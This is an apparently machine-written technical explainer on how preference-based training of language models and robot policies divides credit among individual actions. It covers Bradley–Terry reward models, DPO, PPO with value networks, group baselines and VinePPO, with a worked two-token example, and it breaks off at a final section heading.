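# Explicit and implicit rewards in learning from preferences, and how each credits actions

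## Learning from comparisons, and the problem of crediting actions

Learning from preferences is a way to train a machine-learning system when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. A person compares two outputs, such as two replies to the same question or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Training then makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output people picked. Researchers scaled the method up on video games and simulated robots before applying it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

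Each pick applies to a whole output, but the system produces that output through many small choices, such as the hundreds of words in a reply or the long series of motor commands in a clip. Training changes how likely each of those choices is, so some rule has to divide the credit or blame among them. This is called credit assignment. The rule depends on whether the developer first uses the picks to train a separate scoring model or trains the system on them directly.

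### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though a score looks more informative. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a movement for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

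They also tested whether comparisons help when the feedback is free of human inconsistency. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted their reward model either to its comparisons or to its exact reward totals. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither format was consistently better.

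Later studies also found that people judge more consistently when comparing than when rating. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts rate 150 Chinese paintings and also compare them in pairs. Agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, found comparisons faster and more consistent for image captions, though with only eight raters. Neither study concerns chatbot replies, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that their early labellers of text struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

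Comparisons have no zero point and no unit. Zhao and colleagues could rank paintings within a category from comparisons alone, but needed ratings to put different categories on one scale. In language-model training, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every reply on offer can be wrong, and the "chosen" one is then only less wrong than its rival. Common practice is still to train on rankings and keep any ratings as side information.

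### The Bradley–Terry model

People also disagree with one another, and with themselves. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts. When the researchers made these choices themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and favoured the same reply in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one reply much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A sensible model of preference therefore predicts the probability that a person will prefer one response to another. This probability is close to one half when the two are about equally good and close to one when the first is much better.

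The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Read backwards, a preference held with probability $p$ implies a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

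The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the rewards, no matter how many are collected.

The model is also idealised. It puts all judgements on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences, and it assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the options grows. Real raters make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

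### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model that Ziegler and colleagues trained chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by rewarding what they do, the standard description of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains how text generation fits this description. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. This isn't true of a robot, since the same motor command can leave it in different positions depending on slip and friction. It also isn't true of language models that browse the web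 or run code, because their next state includes what the outside world sends back.

The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that gives each possible next token its probability, and here the policy is the language model itself. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The *return* from a step is the total reward collected from there to the end. In many reinforcement learning problems, a discount factor shrinks later rewards. Work on language models usually applies no discount and gives reward only when the response is complete; *Hista and Numca* (2026) sets out the process this way. When the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, every token in a response has the same return, the final score, so the return cannot be used to distinguish good tokens from bad ones.

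Two further quantities can. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the policy carries on from there. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in that state and then carrying on. Their difference is the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the expected final score of a half-written answer is 3, and a particular next token raises it to 4. That token has an advantage of +1, whatever score the finished answer gets. When all the reward comes at the end, the advantages of the tokens in a response add up to its final score minus the score expected at the prompt.

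The superscript $\pi$ shows that value depends on which policy writes the rest of the response. An ambitious opening has a higher value under a policy that can complete it well. For a language model, nobody can compute these expectations exactly because there are too many possible continuations. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that training has to estimate advantages from a finite number of sampled responses.

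### Reward minus divergence

A policy trained only to maximise a learned reward tends to drift into strange text. Developers therefore keep it near a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model as it stood before preference training, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

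averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes. The coefficient β sets the price of departure.

The penalty keeps the policy's text similar to the text people judged, because the reward model is reliable only on such text. It also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, since people judged only the style of a passage and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. But β is hard to set. Training runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, so the team adjusted β during training to hit a target distance.

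The penalty splits exactly into one term per token, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but the human judgement does not split this way.

### One judgement, hundreds of choices

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that a typical response in preference training is about 500 tokens long. Answers to hard mathematical problems range from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens. A preference between two responses is a single yes-or-no fact, but it has to guide the choice of every token.

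The crudest method treats all tokens alike. A widely used training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, scores them, and gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on how that response did against the others. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, object that this shared coefficient does not make the updates at all positions equally useful. Equal treatment can still work because a helpful token appears more often in responses that do well, so over enough samples it is reinforced more than it is penalized. But the training signal is noisy, and the noise increases with response length. Zhang finds the approximation workable for short responses but describes how it fails on long tasks with many turns, where one wrong step at turn three gets the same penalty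 as dozens of correct steps after it.

Christiano and colleagues gave each moment of a robot clip its own reward and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the clips' total rewards. A single comparison constrains only those totals, so it can't distinguish a reward of 2 at the last step from the same 2 spread evenly over the clip. Many comparisons of overlapping behaviour narrow this down, and short clips help because they confine the judgement to a second or two. The reward model learned more per frame from shorter clips but less per clip, and people needed a while just to understand what a very short clip showed.

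Raters of text usually see the complete response, so developers typically learn the reward as if the whole response were one action, but then train the policy token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out this mismatch.

### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses one model to score responses and another to write them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. People first chose the better of two summaries, and their choices trained an explicit reward model, which takes a post and a summary and outputs one number. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to write summaries that score highly. Because the reward model scores only the complete summary, the reinforcement-learning algorithm has to divide credit for that score among the tokens. The algorithm is commonly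 proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses an additional network to estimate the value of each partial response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that any policy is optimal for some reward under the penalised objective above. That implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's choices, without sampling new responses. Like the penalty, the implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token, so it assigns credit to tokens without a further algorithm. This does not guarantee that the credit goes to the tokens that deserve it.

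### A two-token example

In a toy example, each response has two tokens, first A or B, then g or b. The reference policy chooses each token with probability one half. Annotators prefer Ag to any other response 90% of the time and are indifferent among the rest. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Ag's reward exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20. Only differences in reward affect the preference probabilities, so we can set the other three rewards to zero.

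| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ag | 0.25 | 2.20 |
| Ab | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bg | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bb | 0.25 | 0 |

With β = 1, a policy that always wrote Ag would receive the full reward of 2.20, minus a divergence of ln 4, about 1.39, for a net of 0.81. The reference policy has zero divergence and an average reward of 0.55, so its net is also 0.55. The best policy writes Ag more often than the reference policy does, but not always.

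Suppose the policy writes Ab and the annotator prefers Ag. Replacing b with g would have gained 2.20, while replacing A with B would have gained nothing, which suggests that b was the mistake. But b is a mistake only after A, because both endings score zero after B. The annotator judged only complete responses and gave no opinion on A alone. A method that spreads the poor result evenly over both tokens discourages A as much as b, even though the policy can reach Ag only by starting with A.

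## What a separately trained reward model learns from comparisons

An explicit reward model can represent a judgement about a whole output as the sum of the rewards for each step or as a single score for the finished output. Robotics researchers began with step rewards, while developers of language models usually score the finished response.

### Rewards for every step of a clip

The network that Christiano and colleagues trained takes what the robot observes and does at one moment and outputs a number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. For Atari games it takes the last four observations instead. The Bradley–Terry formula then compares the two clips' totals:

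$$\hat P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the network to match these predictions to people's choices as closely as possible. A rating of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip, and the team discarded pairs that people could not compare.

Nobody labels individual steps, but the network produces a reward for each one because the same network scores every step of every clip. Suppose people keep preferring clips in which the robot stays upright, whatever else happens in them. The network can fit all those choices by giving a higher reward to steps where the robot is upright. The reward model then does the credit assignment, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm receives a reward at every step.

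On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task came close to what reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Comparisons made by people were usually a little less effective than those made by a program with access to the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

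The learned step rewards differed from the true ones. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the robot policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest, tentatively, that the network also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes learning easier. Something similar happened in the driving game Enduro, where random exploration rarely leads to overtaking. People favoured any progress towards passing a car, and the policy trained on their choices beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score.

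### One score for a finished response

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and a last layer converts these into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put a linear head in its place. As Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it,

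$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle,$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the hidden representation of the prompt and the complete response, and $u$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h_{x,y}$. The score is the weighted sum. OpenAI built its reward model this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), starting from a GPT-3 model that it had already tuned on written demonstrations.

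For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that minimising it is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 if the preferred response leads by 2.20, and rises to 2.30 if it trails by as much.

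Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's, by an amount proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the observed choice. In the two-token example, annotators pick Ag over Ab nine times in ten. When the gap between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.20, each of the nine choices of Ag widens it with a push of 0.1, and the one choice of Ab narrows it with a push of 0.9. These pushes cancel, so the gap settles at that value.

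The hidden representation depends on every token in the text, so the score can reflect how words combine. But the model does not assign separate rewards to individual tokens.

A newer design keeps the language model's last layer. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) treats reward modelling as next-token prediction. In the version Razin and colleagues describe, the developer asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward, which is still one number for the whole response.

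*RRC* (2026) compares a generative model with a linear-head model, both trained on the same comparisons and starting from the same small Llama model. The generative model ranked responses much more accurately, but using its probabilities as scores improved reinforcement learning only marginally. When a generative model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities of the verdict tokens often collapse, so they no longer measure how much better one response is. These probabilities also reflect the model's confidence, which may not match the strength of people's preferences.

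### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the level of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. This doesn't change which policy is best, because the policy only has to select among responses to a given prompt. But a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero, which set the overall level but left the differences between prompts unchanged, because every prompt received the same shift.

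Comparisons also leave step rewards partly undetermined. When all clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change the model's predictions, so Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to an average of zero. A constant would matter if the policy could prolong an episode, because each extra step would add that constant to the total reward. The team had already removed variable-length episodes, though they did so because the timing of an episode's end reveals information about the task.

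The division of a total among steps is a deeper problem. In the two-token example, all three of these sets of token rewards produce the right totals, 2.20 for Ag and zero for the other responses:

| | A | g after A | b after A | B, and either ending after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late credit | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared credit | 1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Early credit | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 | 0 |

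These reward functions make the same prediction for every comparison of complete responses, so more data of that kind cannot distinguish them. In all of them, g is 2.20 better than b after A, but the amount of credit given to A differs. A learning algorithm that accounts for all future rewards would find the same best policy with any of them. An algorithm that used only the immediate reward would choose A under early or shared credit, but would have no basis for preferring A to B under late credit.

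*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far this freedom goes in tasks with finitely many states and actions. Even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out shifts of reward between earlier and later steps that change every trajectory's total by the same amount. Such shifts are called potential shaping. The freedom disappears if people also compare fragments of every length, including a single step against no step at all. For example, if annotators were indifferent between A alone and B alone, only late credit would fit. Short clips also help because some of them contain a step but not the one that follows it.

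The proof assumes that people judge a fragment only by the reward inside it, and that their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The errors are useful because their frequency shows how large a difference in reward is, whereas error-free choices would show only the order. But a person who prefers A to B because A can lead to Ag is judging what might follow the fragment, and such answers would move the model towards giving credit early.

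### When steps depend on one another

Adding up step rewards also assumes that the reward for each step doesn't depend on earlier steps. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) presents tasks that break this assumption. In one of them, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has picked up a key, but the reward model receives only the agent's current position. The paper draws on multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of items rather than to individual items. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps. The paper's reward models use an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from step to step.

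On the key task, a model without memory predicted the total reward of each trajectory with a mean squared error of 7.76. The team's preferred LSTM model, which outputs a reward at each step and adds them up, reduced this to 0.39. Another LSTM predicted the total directly, and the researchers recovered its step rewards from the change in the prediction at each step. It had the lowest error on totals, 0.36, but its error on individual steps was 0.010, ten times that of the preferred model and about as high as that of the model without memory. A model can predict totals very well and still credit the wrong steps. A program supplied the exact totals in these experiments, whereas human comparisons carry less information and would make the step rewards harder to recover.

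*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including what happens later. The weighting reflects the idea that a few striking moments dominate people's judgement. The human comparisons came from the researchers themselves, who judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset. They then trained policies on fixed recordings with each type of learned reward. In the table, the maze and locomotion scores are relative to an expert's 100, and the robot-arm scores are success rates in percent.

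| Tasks | No memory, equal weights | LSTM, equal weights | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. Memory alone does not explain the gain, since the LSTM also has memory, but the two networks differ in more than their weights. The team also used 300 comparisons to teach a simulated hopping robot a double backflip. A policy trained on memoryless rewards failed to learn it. A reward for a double backflip has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed.

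In the maze clips, the weights spiked at events such as the turn towards the goal or the robot flipping over. Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards $\hat r_t$ alone and leave the use of the weights to future work, so the weights don't assign credit to actions during policy training. The comparisons also constrain only the products of weights and rewards, so a high weight with a modest reward can fit as well as a modest weight with a high reward.

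### Scores for tokens and segments

Developers could apply a linear head after any token to score each partial response, but ordinary training doesn't use those scores, and they are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models from seven starting models and checked whether their scores halfway through two responses predicted which one annotators had preferred. The predictions were correct 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

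Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the loss. The first penalises the squared difference between the score after each token and the final score, and the second does the same for neighbouring scores. Each term treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The score of a partial response then approximates the expected final score, and a token's credit is the change in score it causes.

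This makes the division of credit depend on how often each continuation appears in the training texts, which can vary even when annotators make identical choices. If the training texts continue A with g half the time, the expected final score after A is 1.10. If we count from zero before the first token, as Nikulkov does, this gives the shared-credit row of the table above. If the texts almost always continued A with g, the result would approach early credit, and if they almost always continued it with b, late credit.

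With the largest starting model, accuracy halfway through a response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed the same. A smaller model improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10. But predicting the winner from half a response doesn't mean a model can find the mistake. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions, a version trained only on whether final answers were correct scored 44.9 out of 100. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but it was also nine times larger.

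Single tokens may be too small a unit, since many are only fragments of words. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assigns rewards to short phrases instead. A new segment starts wherever the language model is very uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that words within a phrase are easier to predict. The reward model scores each segment, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the average segment scores of the two responses.

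The team then trained policies with PPO and measured how often a language-model judge preferred their replies to a baseline's, corrected for length. The starting model, a small Phi-3, had a win rate of 18.9%. Training raised this to 31.1% with segment rewards, 27.8% with token rewards and 27.1% with whole-response rewards. When they used an ordinary whole-response reward model to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.4%, below the starting model's. This fits Nikulkov's finding that such reward models give nearly meaningless scores partway through a response.

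Averaging the segment rewards again leaves a constant undetermined. Adding 1 to every segment's reward doesn't change the difference between two responses' averages, but PPO maximises the sum, so the policy would earn 1 more for each extra segment. Yin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the typical reward at each position in a response and dividing by the typical spread at that position. Without this correction, the policy wrote longer replies and its win rate was 19.6%.

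*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) assumes that a response's reward is a sum of token rewards, each linear in known features, and proves a limit on how much total reward the policy loses while learning. That limit concerns the policy's quality, which can be good even if the reward model divides the reward among tokens incorrectly.

Other methods split the reward model's score among tokens after training, without changing the model. They use, for example, its attention weights or each token's marginal contribution to the score, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) splits the score of a model already trained to judge reasoning steps.

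## How reinforcement learning divides a reward model's score among actions

Most reward models for language give a finished response a single number, and reinforcement learning has to turn that number into an adjustment for every token. The training program samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and computes a credit for each token. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive credit, lowers that of tokens with negative credit, and repeats the process with new responses. Methods differ mainly in how they compute the credit.

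### From one score to a credit for each token

The reward model's score counts as a reward for the last token, and the earlier tokens receive none of it. The penalty for departing from the reference policy, by contrast, applies at every token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the reward for token $y_t$, written after the text $s_t$, is

$$r_t = (\text{score, if } y_t \text{ is the last token}) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

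Suppose training on the two-token example has raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. With β = 1, each A now receives a penalty of ln 1.6, about 0.47, and each B receives a bonus of 0.92 because the policy writes it less often than the reference policy does. These amounts only pull the policy back towards its starting point and don't measure which token people would prefer.

Some newer programs, including the one used in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), put the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. The penalty on a token then affects only that token's update, whereas a penalty in the reward also lowers the credit of earlier tokens.

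The update itself follows the policy gradient,

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat A_t \, \nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely, and $\hat A_t$ is the token's credit. Training moves the parameters in that direction if the credit is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

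Several ways of crediting an action give the same average update. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists them: the total reward of the whole sequence, the reward that follows the action, that reward minus a baseline, the action-value, and the advantage. A baseline doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. This is because the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, so pushing all of them equally has no net effect. But the choices differ greatly in how much the update varies from sample to sample, and the advantage gives close to the least variation.

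In the two-token example, suppose the policy equals the reference policy, so that the penalty is zero and the average score is 0.55. If this average is the baseline for every token, both tokens of Ag get a credit of 2.20 − 0.55 = +1.65, and both tokens of Ab get 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. In Ab, A gets the same negative credit as b, although only b was a mistake.

Using exact values credits the two tokens separately. The expected final score is 0.55 at the prompt, 1.10 after A and 0 after B. Writing A therefore has an advantage of +0.55, whatever comes next. After A, g has an advantage of +1.10 and b has an advantage of −1.10. Writing B has an advantage of −0.55, and both endings after B have an advantage of 0.

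The crude credit is still right on average, but it is noisier. Half of the responses that begin with A continue with g and half with b, so the average credit for A is (1.65 − 0.55)/2 = +0.55, the same as its exact advantage. With exact values, each of the four responses raises the log-odds of A against B by 0.275. With the single baseline, the average increase is also 0.275, but Ag raises the log-odds by 0.825, the two B responses raise them by 0.275 each, and Ab lowers them by 0.275, so one sample in four moves the policy the wrong way.

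### The value network in PPO

PPO uses a value network's predictions instead of exact values. Developers usually start with a copy of the reference policy or the reward model and give it an output layer that produces one number after each token. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the total reward that followed. Half of the responses that continue from A earn 2.20 and half earn nothing. The average minimizes squared error, so the prediction after A moves towards 1.10.

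PPO then compares successive predictions. The temporal-difference error of a token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward at that step plus the change in the predicted future reward. For a token in the middle of a response, leaving the penalty aside, it is simply the rise or fall in the predicted score. If the predictions are exact, it equals the token's advantage, because adding a token to a text always leads to the same next state.

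Predictions are never exact, so Schulman and colleagues mix the temporal-difference errors with the outcome that actually occurred. Without discounting, generalised advantage estimation gives each token the credit

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the token's own temporal-difference error counts. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward that actually followed minus the value predicted before the token. The table works this out for the two responses that begin with A.

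| Value predictions | λ | A in Ag | g in Ag | A in Ab | b in Ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.55 | 1 | +1.65 | +1.65 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Exact | 1 | +1.65 | +1.10 | −0.55 | −1.10 |
| Exact | 0 | +0.55 | +1.10 | +0.55 | −1.10 |
| Always 0.55 | 0 | 0 | +1.65 | 0 | −0.55 |

At λ = 1, a b that follows A still lowers A's credit even when the predictions are exact, because that credit includes everything that happened afterwards. At λ = 0 this effect disappears, but only if the predictions are right. If the network predicts 0.55 everywhere, A gets no credit. The policy then learns to write g after A but never learns to prefer A to B, however many responses it samples. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data, which would average out noise.

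In practice, developers of language models set λ near 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best. The experiments in *S2T-RLHF* used 0.95. At that setting, a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so the credit an early token gets in a long reply depends almost entirely on the value network.

PPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Calling this ratio $\rho_t$, training maximises

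$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a token with positive credit by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective for that batch any further. If A has positive credit and its probability starts at 0.5, the incentive to raise it stops at 0.6. Clipping limits the size of the step but doesn't change which tokens receive credit.

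### One credit for the whole response

The value network needs a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that it takes 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, including the data that the training algorithm stores for it. Two popular methods avoid using a value network by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and using the group's scores to set the baseline.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gives every token in a response the same credit, which is the response's score minus the average score of the other responses in its group. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group contains each of the example's four responses once, the credits per token are as follows.

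| Response | Score | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ag | 2.20 | +2.20 | +1.73 |
| Ab, Bg or Bb | 0 | −0.73 | −0.58 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues note that including a response's own score in its baseline introduces a bias. For groups of a fixed size, this only multiplies every credit by the same factor, here three quarters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. A group with scores of 0.02, 0, 0 and 0 gets the same credits as this one, so a difference that may be only reward-model error can cause a full-sized update.

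Group baselines have an advantage over value networks when the scores come from human comparisons, because subtracting the group average removes each prompt's arbitrary score level. A value network has to learn that level for each prompt.

The group average estimates the value of the prompt, but both methods also treat it as the value of every partial response. In the response Ab, A therefore gets the same negative credit as b.

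### How accurate the value estimates are

Methods that treat all tokens alike often match PPO, which is surprising if PPO's value network identifies the tokens that matter. To test whether it does, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on school and competition mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so no errors from a learned reward model could affect the results.

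The true value at each reasoning step was measured by having the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point and counting the correct answers. For the larger model on competition problems, the value network's predictions started out inaccurate and improved until about 65% fell within 0.05 of the true value. The network sometimes gave high values to solutions almost certain to fail. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, possibly because later steps look less like the training data.

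The team then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than picking at random. Yet the share of variance it explained, the standard measure of a value network's quality, looked good at 0.7 to 0.9. A network can do well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution.

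VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. This is possible because a language model can resume from any point in a text by rereading the text up to there. At the start of each reasoning step, the program samples nine continuations from the current policy and uses the share that end correctly as the value. Every token in a step receives the change in this share over that step as its credit.

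In one solution, to a problem asking for the vertex of a parabola, the two steps that completed the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and all the others received zero. In another, to a problem asking for g(4) given a formula for g(f(x)), the model set x to 4 instead of setting f(x) to 4, and that step received −0.6. But in a third solution, a correct line of algebra received −0.3 and the next line +0.4. The credit measures how a step changes this policy's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. Sampling also adds noise. When the true chance is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations has a standard error of 0.17.

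VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. It reached higher test accuracy than PPO, RLOO and GRPO with both models on both sets of problems. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. The extra sampling made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to reach PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps to match PPO | Reduction in total time |
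|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The gap between PPO and VinePPO reflects two changes, better value estimates and a lower λ, though Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute all of it to the first. Their PPO runs used λ = 1, while VinePPO takes the difference between neighbouring values, as at λ = 0. At λ = 1, even a perfect value network would have left PPO's early steps with credit for everything that followed, as the second row of the λ table shows. The two changes are connected, since a low λ is only safe when the value estimates are good.

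The results also come from short solutions of at most 1,024 tokens, with a reward that a program can check with almost no computation. A learned reward model would have to score every extra continuation, and any mistakes it made would carry over into the values.

### Spreading the score over the tokens

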